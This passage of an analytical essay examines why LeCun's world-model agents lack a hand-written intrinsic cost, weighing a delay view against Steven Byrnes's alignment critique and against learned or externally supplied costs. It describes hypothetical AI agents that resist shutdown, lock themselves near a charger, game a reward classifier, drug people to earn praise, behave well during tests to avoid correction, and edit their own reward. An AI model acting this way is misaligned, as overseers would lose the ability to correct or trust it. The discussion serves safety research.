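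He took the same position in Seoul on 12 October. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reports him as saying that the incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risk. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said there that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a more favorable view of fine-tuning than the one he gave in Paris.

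Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* records another occasion on which LeCun compared AI safety with aviation. The comparison suits some guardrails better than others. Aircraft engineers know what engine failure is and can run an engine on a test stand until it fails. A team could similarly use dummies to test a rule against hitting people. It is much less clear what a test for empathy would measure.

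### AMI Labs

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) recounts that LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and that he raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding for AMI Labs. If the intrinsic-cost module was only waiting for money and staff, AMI Labs would be an obvious place to build it.

In June 2026, AMI Labs promised on its website to build systems that "plan action sequences to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". The wording closely follows LeCun's talks. The site listed industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses, but it included no cost function, list of guardrails or method for testing them. In September, Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models, said it was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping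 a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

This silence is weak evidence either way. AMI Labs may have a working module that it hasn't published, or it may not have started on one. Its choice of markets matters more. In a chemical plant, many of the dangerous quantities are temperatures and pressures that sensors already measure, and a guardrail can be a simple upper limit on each, so the company could keep its promise to industrial customers without writing a cost term for submission or empathy.

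### Whether the world model has to come first

A good reason to build the world model first is that a guardrail in a planner scores predicted states, so it can only be as reliable as the predictions. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will stop, and the pedestrian walks on, even a flawless collision term will give the plan a cost of zero. LeCun said in April 2026 that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Prediction is necessary for safety on this account, but it isn't sufficient, because a model can predict a fire accurately without scoring it as bad.

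*Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that preprints LeCun's circle published in late May show that current world models are also brittle.

Another reason for the delay is that a cost term written for one encoder will not work with another, because each encoder represents information differently. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised this point in the comments on his post *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He asked how the intrinsic cost can be immutable while learning keeps changing the latent variables it takes as input. On the delay view, the simple answer is to finish training the encoder, freeze it, and then write the cost.

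However, researchers have been able to do this for some time. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC both used frozen encoders. Some useful cost terms would not need the latent state. Each action in V-JEPA 2-AC is a movement of the gripper, so the planner could estimate future gripper positions by adding the planned movements to the current position, and penalise any position inside a forbidden zone. This would take a few lines of code and would not require a better world model.

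The delay view therefore combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that researchers could not build the module yet because the world model wasn't good enough, which is plausible for rules about people, whose movements are hard to predict. The second is that they could have built some of it and didn't bother, which better explains why the simple terms are missing.

In the 2022 proposal, LeCun also writes that passive video may not be enough to train a world model for a complex environment, and that an agent may have to collect informative data itself. Doing so "may require intrinsic motivation modules" that direct the agent towards situations its model predicts badly. If so, part of the intrinsic cost has to exist before the world model is finished. Researchers have been able to postpone this part because they have made much progress without it, using internet video and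 recorded robot movements.

### Easy rules and easy functions

LeCun says objectives are easy to write in the sense that writing one for an agent to minimise is simpler to engineer than programming its behaviour directly. These are two of the four ways he lists to specify what an agent does. The other two are training the agent to copy an expert's actions and having it infer an objective from those actions.

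Keeping a robot's battery charged is clearly easier to specify as an objective than as a set of programmed behaviours. The behaviours would need a rule for when to go to the charger, another for when the robot is carrying something, another for when someone has blocked the way, and so on. The objective can be a single term, and the planner works out the rest. But an objective can still be hard to write, even when it is much easier than writing the full set of behaviours.

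The kitchen-knife rule is a fair test, because LeCun chose it as an example of a simple one. One version is

cost = v × n × (1 + 4k)

where v is the speed of the robot's hand in metres per second, n is 1 if a person is within 1.5 metres and 0 otherwise, and k is 1 if the hand holds a knife and 0 otherwise. (The numbers are invented.) A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second next to a person costs 0.5 when empty and 2.5 when holding a knife. In an empty room, it costs nothing. So LeCun is right that the rule is short, and nobody needs a new theory to write it down.

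The main objection to the delay view is that even when a rule is easy to state in words and to write as a function of v, n and k, the planner does not yet have all of those inputs. The robot can measure v at its joints and calculate it for planned movements, but n depends on where people will be, so it needs a readout from a predicted latent state. The robot might know k from its own records if it logs what it picks up, but otherwise k needs a readout too.

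Kim and colleagues trained the readouts for their parking system on labelled data. If the same approach works for readouts of people and knives, the missing step is ordinary perception work, and the module can reasonably be called delayed.

Submission and empathy are different, because perfect perception would not be enough. Even if the robot knew exactly where everyone was, what they were saying and how they felt, its designers would still have to decide whose instruction counts when two people disagree, and whether empathy forbids a painful injection. LeCun is right that many guardrails are simple, but he put these two first in his reply to Hinton and gave no formula for either.

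### Evolution and law as precedents

In his reply to Hinton, LeCun also appeals to biology. Evolution hardwired parental drives that make animals care for their young, protect them and sometimes defer to them. LeCun says that, as a side effect, humans and many other animals also protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat.

This is good evidence that inherited drives can produce care for others in a brain that learns a great deal. It is weaker evidence that engineers can soon do the same, because evolution tested variants over an enormous number of generations and left no formula to copy. A drive that evolved for offspring but also responds to kittens is probably reacting to cues such as large eyes and small size, rather than to kinship itself. This is harmless in a parent, but a guardrail with the same weakness might protect a mannequin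 and fail to protect a person under a blanket.

Law making is a more awkward precedent. The rules people write for companies and governments, which are more capable than any individual, often work, but partly because judges interpret them in cases the drafters did not foresee and legislators amend them when someone finds a loophole. The intrinsic cost has no judge to interpret it, and LeCun wants it to be immutable. Designers could revise the function through trial and error in a sandbox before freezing it, but they would fix only the loopholes that turn up during testing.

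### What benchmarks reward

LeCun does not give incentives as the reason for the missing module, and the evidence for this premise is indirect. In his interview with Manyika, he says more generally that the commercial value of research may take many years to show, so "scientists have to score something sooner", and that conference papers and citations are ways of scoring. He also says that he tried to run Meta's research laboratory by hiring good people, pointing them in a good direction and getting out of their way. In a laboratory run like that, the director's proposal can go unbuilt if no researcher expects it to lead to a paper.

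JEPA planning papers mostly measure success at reaching goals, and a guardrail can easily lower that score. Suppose two planners each attempt 50 deliveries along a corridor with people in it. The first arrives 45 times but bumps into someone on 10 of those trips. The second has a guardrail that penalizes collisions, and it arrives 41 times without bumping into anyone. A benchmark that counts only arrivals scores them 90% and 82%, so it ranks the planner with the guardrail second.

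Hand-written terms are also unlikely to appeal to a field that is proud of learning from raw video. The abstract of *V-JEPA 2*, which Language Log reprints, highlights that the robot picked up and placed objects "without any task-specific training or reward". A penalty for hitting people would not strictly contradict this claim, because it would not be specific to a task.

The parking experiments also support the premise. Kim and colleagues measured harm, counting broken rules as well as successes, and they did build a guardrail. With a trailer, the guardrail raised their success rate.

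Incentives are a weaker explanation for the module's absence at AMI Labs, which has private funding and says it wants to work where safety matters most. If benchmarks were the main obstacle, the company should be able to ignore them.

### What the view predicts

If the view is right, an intrinsic cost should follow without new theory once world models are good enough. This prediction is hard to test because it includes no date by which they should be good enough. In 2024, LeCun put human-level AI years to decades away. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to it, and that AI has always turned out harder than expected. The module could still be missing in 2030 without contradicting the prediction or LeCun's estimates.

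This view can be tested sooner on the cost terms that don't depend on a better world model. If the module is only delayed, a team with a frozen encoder and an existing planner should be able to add a battery term, a force limit and a forbidden zone fairly quickly and without much trouble. Rules about people should follow as predictions of human movement improve, and engineers should be able to transfer those rules to a new encoder by retraining the functions that read its output. The parking system gives this prediction a little support, since it combined a frozen world model and labelled data with established methods from control engineering.

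It would be evidence against this view if companies sold capable JEPA robots whose safety still came entirely from speed limits and emergency stops outside the planner. It would be stronger evidence if teams with accurate world models repeatedly failed to write the cost terms for submission and empathy. LeCun told Manyika that advanced machine intelligence still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". The delay view is correct only if none of those breakthroughs concerns the cost, and he did not say that any of them does.

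## The view that nobody knows what to write in it

Steven Byrnes thinks one of the missing breakthroughs does concern the cost. Byrnes trained as a physicist and studies AI safety and brain algorithms at Astera, an organisation that is trying to build brain-like AI. In his 2023 post on LeCun's proposal, he accepts that the architecture could lead to very capable agents. But he objects that nobody can write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect such an agent to stay under human control, or to care about people, while still being able to do work such as original scientific research.

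Byrnes argues that the drives LeCun proposes, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, each give a capable agent reasons to take control of its situation. Leaving these drives out wouldn't remove those reasons, because ordinary tasks create them too. He concludes that the agent needs a built-in concern for people, and he thinks nobody knows how to write one.

### Why a hungry robot would want control of the charger

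Many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Staying switched on, gathering resources and stopping people from changing the goal all help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if its designers gave it no drive to preserve itself.

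Byrnes applies this to three drives on LeCun's list. A robot with a hunger term does better if it never depends on people to recharge it. It might sweet-talk them into plugging it in, or arrange to charge itself without asking. A robot with a pain term does better if nobody can hurt it or refuse it help. A robot with a curiosity term does better if nobody can confine it to dull work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot plans ten hours ahead and its only cost is the battery term from the stuck-door example, 1 minus the charge. The staff remember to plug it in nine nights out of ten, and the cost then averages 0.1 an hour, or 1 for the night. When they forget, it averages 0.8 an hour, or 8 for the night, so relying on the staff has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. If the robot locks itself in the charging room, it is sure to be charged and the cost is 1. The planner therefore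 chooses the locked room, although its cost has no term for locks, staff or control.

None of the JEPA planners described above could form this plan, because they plan only a short way ahead and don't predict what staff will do overnight. Byrnes is writing about the agents LeCun hopes to build, not these prototypes.

LeCun has rejected this line of argument. In 2019 he debated it with Russell and others on Facebook, and linked to a Scientific American article he had co-written, which argues that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. The robot above has no such drive, but it locks the door because it has a battery term and can predict what the staff will do.

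Byrnes gives two reasons why deleting the three drives, the obvious remedy, wouldn't be enough. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to work at all, and LeCun himself suspects that passive video won't teach it everything. An ordinary task also has the same effect as a drive, because an agent that has to design a better solar cell will get further with more laboratory time, more money and nobody able to interrupt it.

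Guardrails could forbid particular methods, such as locking doors, but the planner could find another that the designers hadn't thought of. Byrnes therefore wants the agent to treat kindness as an end in itself. In LeCun's design, this motive has to come from the social terms.

### The social terms, taken literally

LeCun describes the social terms in a few phrases. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), a set of questions and answers, Byrnes suggests a quick test for any objective of this kind, which is to put the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of it. The phrase helps people think of methods that the designers never intended. Applied to LeCun's terms, it gives results like these:

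| Social term | What the designers hope for | Another way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Human company | A robot that likes working among people | Stopping people from leaving |
| Praise | Useful work that earns thanks | Threatening people until they praise it |
| Joy in people nearby | Kindness | Drugging people |
| Pain in people | Help for the injured | Keeping away from the injured |

A designer could add a term to penalize each entry in the last column, but would first have to think of that entry. The terms also omit many things people care about, such as consent, honesty and being left alone.

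### A classifier for joy, praise and pain

LeCun gives no method for computing the social terms, so Byrnes guesses at one and invites LeCun to correct him. The robot first records video and sound while it moves around, perhaps at random. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings for any frame, with a negative weight on pain. The designers then freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost, alongside the terms for the robot's own pain and curiosity.

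One commenter suggested starting from a network that had already learned from unlabelled video. Byrnes agreed that any competent team would do that, but he doesn't think training the classifier is the hard part. A JEPA agent would have a suitable encoder anyway.

His main example of what could go wrong is an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin. In their delirium, they keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The table below uses the ratings Byrnes suggests for this scene, including a 0 for pain, although his scale starts at 1. The other two scenes are invented for comparison. For simplicity, the score is the sum of the first four ratings minus the pain rating, and the agent's cost is the negative of the score.

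| Scene | Interaction | Joy | Company | Praise | Pain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy session | 9 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Family dinner | 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Drugged patients | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

The classifier's output is correct, since the patients are euphoric and are praising the machine. The fault is in the five questions, none of which covers whether the patients agreed to this or would have wanted it the day before. More labelled video would therefore not help, though better questions might.

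Another commenter suggested it would be better to ask how people would judge the outcome now if they knew all about it and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes agrees that LeCun's proposal can be made less bad and says he can easily think of ways to do it. But he distinguishes a cost that might turn out well from one that gives strong reason to expect a good outcome, and he has no candidate for the second.

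The same commenter pointed out that some moral theories might approve of the drugged patients, since they feel more pleasure and less pain than before. Byrnes replied that this is only one of nearly endless odd cases in which the classifier would give unwanted results, so even someone who cared only about pleasure would have no reason to expect the agent to settle on it.

Byrnes also doesn't claim that the agent would necessarily seek out drugged patients. He notes that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, although his brain would presumably find it rewarding. What an agent pursues depends partly on what it has learned to expect, and in LeCun's design the trainable critic learns those expectations.

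### Errors that the planner looks for

In Byrnes's reconstruction, both the classifier and the critic have to give correct outputs for inputs very unlike those they trained on, and he doubts that either would.

The classifier learns from recordings of ordinary rooms and then has to score everything the agent perceives. Byrnes imagines an agent that finds it pleasant to watch films of happy people, because the classifier mistakes the films for real company. The agent starts making its own films and discovers that certain textures raise the score further. It ends up watching a strange-looking film on a loop, with no people involved. The film is an adversarial example, an input tuned until a network gives the wrong output. It is harmless until someone tries to switch it off, because the agent then has a reason to stop them.

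The critic learns from states the agent has been in, but must judge plans whose results resemble nothing in its experience. This matters most for an agent that can invent new technology. If the critic wrongly scores a bizarre plan as excellent, the agent will regard it as a brilliant solution. The intrinsic cost may give a bad score after the agent carries out the plan, and the critic will learn from it. But as Byrnes notes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), some plans can't be corrected afterwards, such as those in which the agent copies itself elsewhere or edits its own reward function.

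He gives a human example of the critic overriding the built-in drives. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they expect to become addicted, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, in effect editing their own reward function. This is good for them, but a designer who relied on a fixed reward function to control an agent would be alarmed if the agent did the same.

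Errors in the critic would do somewhat less harm in LeCun's design than Byrnes's account suggests, because the intrinsic cost also scores every state the world model predicts. The critic matters most for what happens after the plan ends, so an agent with long-term goals would still depend on it a good deal.

These errors matter more than they would if the agent came across them only by chance, because a planner searches for states with low costs, including those that wrongly receive one. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives the top score to one scene in 10,000. V-JEPA 2-AC compared 8,000 candidate actions before each step. If each candidate independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to such a scene, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. The planner would then choose that candidate, because it has the best score. A real search is worse in one respect,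 since each round concentrates on the region that scored well in the previous round.

Byrnes considers adding a penalty for anything unfamiliar, so that the planner stays close to states where the classifier is reliable. He sees some promise in this, but expects it to prevent the agent from having new ideas, which is much of the reason for building one. In his 2026 questions and answers, he predicts that developers would get disappointing results and reduce the penalty. His argument is persuasive for a research agent, but much less so for a warehouse robot, which doesn't need new ideas. A frozen classifier with a strong penalty might work quite well there.

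### Objections and replies

The most natural objection is that humans also have hunger, pain and curiosity, and many are excellent colleagues. Byrnes answers that humans also have drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms. Sociopaths have hunger, pain and curiosity too, but treating them kindly doesn't reliably make them kind in return. They may cooperate only while it suits them.

Byrnes often uses human kindness as evidence that the problem has a solution, but he doesn't consider it strong evidence. For all he knows, the drives produce kindness only in someone who grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, which would be very hard to arrange for an AI.

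Others might say that LeCun wrote a vision paper, and that every part of it is harder than its few pages suggest. Byrnes answers that the order of research matters. He compares the proposal to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that spends only a few sentences on whether the species would care about humans. Nobody knows whether that problem can be solved, and solving it may take a long time. If researchers finish everything else first, they could publish instructions for building powerful agents before anyone knows how to make them friendly. This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that the intrinsic cost is harder to write than the other parts.

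Byrnes may also have attacked the wrong design, since, as a commenter pointed out, the intrinsic cost would read latent states, not pixels. Byrnes had considered this, and replied that the classifier might then generalise better but that people would find the labelling harder. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the latent state may reflect how the agent is thinking about that person, so the right label could depend on which aspect the agent has in mind. Labellers can't tell this from a vector of unnamed numbers. The critic's problem is the same whether the intrinsic cost reads latent states or pixels.

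In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov responds to Byrnes by adding a module called the Altruism Controller to LeCun's design. The module is meant to push the agent towards more prosocial plans, partly by learning from cases where the agent unexpectedly failed. Leventov concedes that the controller could also fail, or a robot could tamper with it. He adds that a robot able to tamper with itself could also change the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost.

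LeCun proposes getting guardrails right by trial and error in a sandbox, which suggests another reply. Designers can watch the agent and fix the cost when it misbehaves. Byrnes agrees that this works today and expects it to keep working for a while. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle, because such an agent would behave well during the tests.

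Byrnes also doubts that seeing bad behaviour tells anyone how to fix it. A graduate student once evolved a program to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. It learned to play moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. A programmer can prevent this by limiting the size of the board, but the program's only aim is still to win. Researchers have collected many such cases over the decades, but Byrnes points out that they still have no general solution. The student's program was harmless because it couldn't affect anything outside the game.

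Finally, an agent could be cautious. LeCun's planner can penalise the spread of possible costs as well as their average, so the agent might choose a modest, certain result over a gamble on seizing control. A commenter on Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) makes a similar case, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. In the post, Byrnes warns that an agent that lacks kindness and merely avoids the risk of getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Caution would therefore protect people best while the agent is weak.

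### What Byrnes has found since 2023

Byrnes thinks the function is unknown but not hopelessly complicated. In the comments on his 2023 post, he guessed that the human brain's counterpart of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps the low thousands. He thought only a fraction of those lines would matter for AI but added that, unfortunately, nobody knows what they are. If his guess is roughly right, engineers could build the module fairly quickly once someone found the right lines.

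In a 2025 post on the "Era of Experience", Byrnes applies the same criticism to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. They suggest that a neural network could compute an agent's reward from signals such as heart rate or exam results, and that users could adjust it through feedback. Byrnes objects that an agent rewarded for the steps on someone's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. He says that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan.

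In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that researchers have neglected the subject. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He calls LeCun's treatment of the intrinsic cost "cursory and flawed", but credits LeCun with having a proposal at all, since most researchers in the field don't. This neglect is as consistent with the delay view as with his own, because if hardly anyone has tried to write these functions, it is difficult to tell whether they are hard to write or just unpopular to work on.

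The same post illustrates the difficulty with an idea that sounds good, punishing an AI for lying. Only detected lies can be punished, so this amounts to punishing the AI for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad idea. The companion post, *Reward Function Design*, calls reward functions "behaviorist" if they depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Byrnes expects all of them to lead eventually to agents that hide their misbehaviour.

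He thinks human social drives work differently, because they also respond to a person's own thoughts. If you see a large spider and close your eyes, you don't feel safe, because you still believe the spider is there, whereas a simple detector of visible spiders would switch off. The frozen video classifier has the same weakness, since a robot could lower its cost by turning its camera away from someone in pain. A term that responded to the robot's belief that someone was in pain would avoid this. LeCun's intrinsic cost reads latent states, which could include such beliefs, so his design allows such a term, but he doesn't describe one.

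The biggest change came in the 2026 *Notes*, where Byrnes describes two social drives he thinks the brain has and tries to apply them to AI. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes a person feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. The other, Approval Reward, makes a person feel good when they think someone they admire thinks well of them. People can get some of this reward just by imagining the other person's reaction, and Byrnes thinks pride and much of ordinary honesty come from this.

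Sympathy Reward is close to LeCun's terms for joy and pain in others. Byrnes writes that, on its own, it would lead a powerful agent to put people on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would restrain the agent, because one that took pride in respecting people's wishes wouldn't drug them. LeCun's list includes praise, but praise comes from other people, and an agent can get more of it by flattering or forcing them. Byrnes wants an agent that cares about deserving approval, which is harder to specify.

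To build these drives into an AI, designers would first have to find the concepts of human emotions inside its trained network and label them. They would then have to make sure the AI uses those concepts when it thinks about people, and connect them to the reward. Byrnes leans towards having programmers inspect the network for emotion concepts it has formed from watching people. He says that a detailed model of human emotions would help but that nobody has one.

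The agent might still extend its sympathy to teddy bears or withhold it from some people. Its honesty might depend on a slight chance of getting caught, and disappear once it became much more powerful than the people around it. Each drive also needs the right strength. Too much sympathy would override every other drive and too little would have no effect, so Byrnes expects a workable range in between but doesn't know where it is. These strengths correspond to the weights uᵢ in LeCun's formula, so the module would remain unfinished until someone found them, even with a complete list of social terms.

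Byrnes also describes a dilemma that bears on LeCun's decision to freeze the intrinsic cost. If designers keep updating an agent's basic reactions from new labels, the agent will eventually reach situations in which the labels no longer measure what the designers intended. If they stop, the reactions lose their meaning as the agent's understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but mostly prefers to keep updating. Designers who freeze a social classifier before deployment are choosing to stop.

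His preferred plan in the *Notes* is to build an AI that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He writes that he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that the alternatives seem worse. So he now has a rough account of the brain's social drives, where he once had none, but he cannot yet say what code an engineer should write. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), an announcement of his revised introductory series, likewise treats the design of reward functions as unsolved.

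In the questions and answers from July 2026, Byrnes restates the original claim in general terms, writing that nobody knows how to write a Python function about the real world that would be safe to maximise ruthlessly. He names AMI Labs among the groups building agents of the kind he fears. He also rejects replacing the classifier with a large language model as judge. He expects that a resourceful person who was paid to get high scores from such a judge, and had years to practise, would learn to trick it, and that a capable agent would do the same.

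Byrnes also answers LeCun's appeal to evolution. He cites an estimate that evolution's search used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. AI developers can't repeat that search, so they have to write most of the function by hand. They could let a computer tune a few remaining numbers, but Byrnes thinks nobody knows enough yet to set up a search containing even one good answer. He still believes a solution probably exists.

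### Whether LeCun has replied

In his 2023 post, Byrnes asked for specific pseudocode that LeCun believed would lead to a controllable or kind agent. He ended by encouraging LeCun to work on the problem and offering to discuss it with him. LeCun doesn't seem to have provided the pseudocode. The forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* complains that he hasn't responded to any criticism of his alignment plan, and links to Byrnes's post as an example. But LeCun argues with critics often and in many places, so a short reply on social media could easily have gone unnoticed.

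In his later statements about guardrails, LeCun names more cost terms but doesn't say how to compute them. When he compares AI safety with aviation, he assumes that engineers can keep refining a design as they learn from its faults. He and Byrnes disagree about whether designers will be able to see and correct an agent's failures before they do serious harm.

### What better world models would change

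If Byrnes is right, better world models will not by themselves produce an intrinsic cost. A perfect world model could predict everything the drugged patients would do and say, but the designers would still have to supply a function that scored the scene as bad. Better prediction could even make a poorly written cost more dangerous, because the planner would find more ways to exploit it. If the delay view is right, by contrast, rules about people should become easier to write and enforce as prediction improves.

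Byrnes's argument also suggests that engineers should be able to write a hunger term, which he says could simply check the battery, but that progress should stop at social terms. These should work in early tests and then fail in new ways as planners get stronger, with each repair lasting only until the planner finds a way around it. If a social term kept working without repairs while its designers repeatedly strengthened the planner, that would be good evidence that he is wrong.

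The view is less convincing as an explanation of why the module is missing today. It doesn't explain why battery terms and force limits are also missing, since they need no theory of kindness. Byrnes also doesn't cite any team that tried to write a social term for a JEPA planner and gave up. He makes a good case that a social term fit for a very capable agent would be hard to write, but the prototypes push blocks and pick up cups in tests without people, so their builders have not yet had to try.

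## The view that the cost should be learned or supplied from outside

The prototypes do without social terms, and perhaps agents should do without hardwired drives. On this view, what an agent should care about doesn't belong in a fixed, hand-written module, so nobody should expect to see one. Nobody has argued this as a single position. In one version, from the people who build JEPA planners, a person gives the agent each goal when it is needed. In another, from work on reward learning, the agent infers its values from people. Roman Leventov, in a 2023 reply to Byrnes, would give much of the intrinsic-cost module's job to other modules.

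### A goal given at run time

*LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes the model inside the parking system, aims for "generic, task-agnostic world models" that learn without rewards. *VJEPA* (2026) warns that reward signals entangle what a model learns about the world with one particular task. This concern, like the one behind DINO-WM, is about task rewards and doesn't count against a separate intrinsic cost. LeCun's agent has a hand-written cost and a critic that learns to predict it, so *VJEPA* is only half right when it describes his design as planning without "explicit reward modeling".

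Supplying goals from outside works well for ordinary tasks, and the goal no longer has to be a picture. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, let the user type an instruction. Their model predicts the result of each candidate plan, and a frozen network turns both that result and the instruction into vectors, u and v. The planning cost is

C = −(u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is lowest when the two vectors point the same way. In simulation, the planner solved 87% of 288 tasks with instructions and visual cues that were new to it. Ten models that map images and instructions directly to actions averaged 22%, even after fine-tuning. The world model had learned from video and actions alone, with no language labels.

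Another argument for leaving drives out is safety. A robot with a permanent battery term in its cost always has a reason to secure its charger, while one that only has to fetch a cup has no such reason after delivering it. Tasks also create reasons to seek control, as Byrnes argues, but a short task creates weaker ones than a permanent drive.

Curiosity is the hardest drive to give up, because the world model needs varied data. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares several built-in drives as ways of collecting that data, in simulated bodies and in a survival game called Craftax. Curiosity gave the best models for tasks the agent had not trained on. In the body-control tasks, such a model could match or nearly match an agent trained on the task itself. This suggests that designers could use curiosity during training and remove it before anyone uses the robot. That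 compromise wouldn't suit an agent that has to keep learning while in use, as LeCun's is supposed to.

### What the goal leaves out

A goal given at run time usually describes only the result someone wants. *WorldPlanner* (2025) illustrates this, although it presents the example as a strength. Its planner can use the same world model to move three cubes to their targets or only one. To move only one, it masks the rest of the image and measures the distance to the goal for that cube. If pushing that cube knocked another off the table, the cost would probably hardly change, because the second cube is outside the mask.

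An instruction in words can at least mention side effects, which a photograph often can't. Someone could ask Li and colleagues' planner to put a cup on the shelf without breaking anything. But its cost measures overall resemblance between the instruction and the outcome, so a well-placed cup might offset a broken vase. The user would also have to remember to add the condition every time. Byrnes's post on the "Era of Experience" gives a more harmful example. If a user asks a powerful agent to improve their fitness, and the agent's reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, it could force them to exercise forever and stop them from switching it off.

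A more promising answer is for the operator to attach the same conditions to every request automatically. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes a model that would make this easier. Part of its latent state consists of named symbols, and its reward prediction depends only on those. A user can therefore supply a new reward function over the same symbols, and the model adapts without further experience. If one of the symbols recorded whether a person was in the robot's path, the operator could add a penalty for that to every task. But a standing list of penalties is an intrinsic cost stored outside the agent. Someone still has to write it, and the model must already have the symbols it refers to.

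Leventov warns in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* that a totally subservient robot could be dangerous in the hands of someone with bad intentions. If every value comes from the user, the robot has no basis for refusing harmful requests.

### Inferring the cost from behaviour

The second version accepts that the agent needs standing values but has it learn them. The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning, which LeCun lists in the 2022 proposal among his four ways to specify behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) explains that a planner uses a world model and a goal to work out how to act, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and someone's behaviour to work out the goal.

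Suppose a robot watches a person carry soup across a room. The direct route takes 5 steps, 3 of them on a white rug, and the way round takes 7. The robot assumes that the person is minimising

cost = steps + w × steps on the rug

and has to find w. The direct route costs 5 + 3w and the way round costs 7. The person goes round, so 7 must be less than 5 + 3w, which means that w is greater than 2/3.

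The robot has learned something nobody programmed, but not much. The weight could be 1 or 1,000, and the difference would matter if someone on the far side of the rug needed help quickly. The person might also have been avoiding a loose floorboard under the rug, in which case w measures the wrong thing. More demonstrations help with both problems if they include situations where the possible explanations lead to different behaviour.

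Another way to get more information is to ask people which of two plans they prefer. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(A) − C(B)))

where C is the cost that the robot is trying to learn. If 98 out of 100 people prefer the way round, the formula gives a difference in cost of about 3.9, and w comes out at about 2. *Traj-LeWM* (2026), which discusses this line of work, shows that a JEPA planner can use a learned cost over the whole predicted path alongside the usual distance at the end. Its learned cost still depends on a goal, so it isn't a set of standing values.

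Learning the cost is attractive because people can show or recognise considerate behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. This answers Byrnes's complaint that nobody knows what to write. Learning works less well for the bodily terms, since no human teacher will demonstrate how to treat an overheated motor, but those terms are easy to write by hand.

LeCun himself would use this method only for the critic and keep the fixed terms.

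### A learner that can influence its lessons

Designers could replace the fixed terms with a cost that is trained on people's behaviour and then frozen. The agent couldn't rewrite such a cost, but the cost might score unfamiliar situations badly. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) reports that the prediction error of reward models trained on labelled examples rose by 138% in new domains.

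The alternative is to let the cost keep learning while the agent acts on it, which brings back the drift that LeCun wanted to prevent by making the module immutable. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out exactly when this goes wrong. In their example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor can ask either parent which to be, and will accept the first answer. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 to a child who has adopted it as a goal, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who has adopted medicine.

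| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, with even odds of either | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor at random, independently | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Settles the career | Riggable |

In the last case, the child isn't learning anything. A child who wants a high score asks the mother and gets 10. Formally, rigging is possible if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might observe, depends on how the agent acts.

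A riggable agent will even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that visiting the mother lowers the value of either career by 1, from 10 to 9 for banking and from 1 to 0 for medicine. The visit is a loss by either standard, but the child still goes, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor without the visit.

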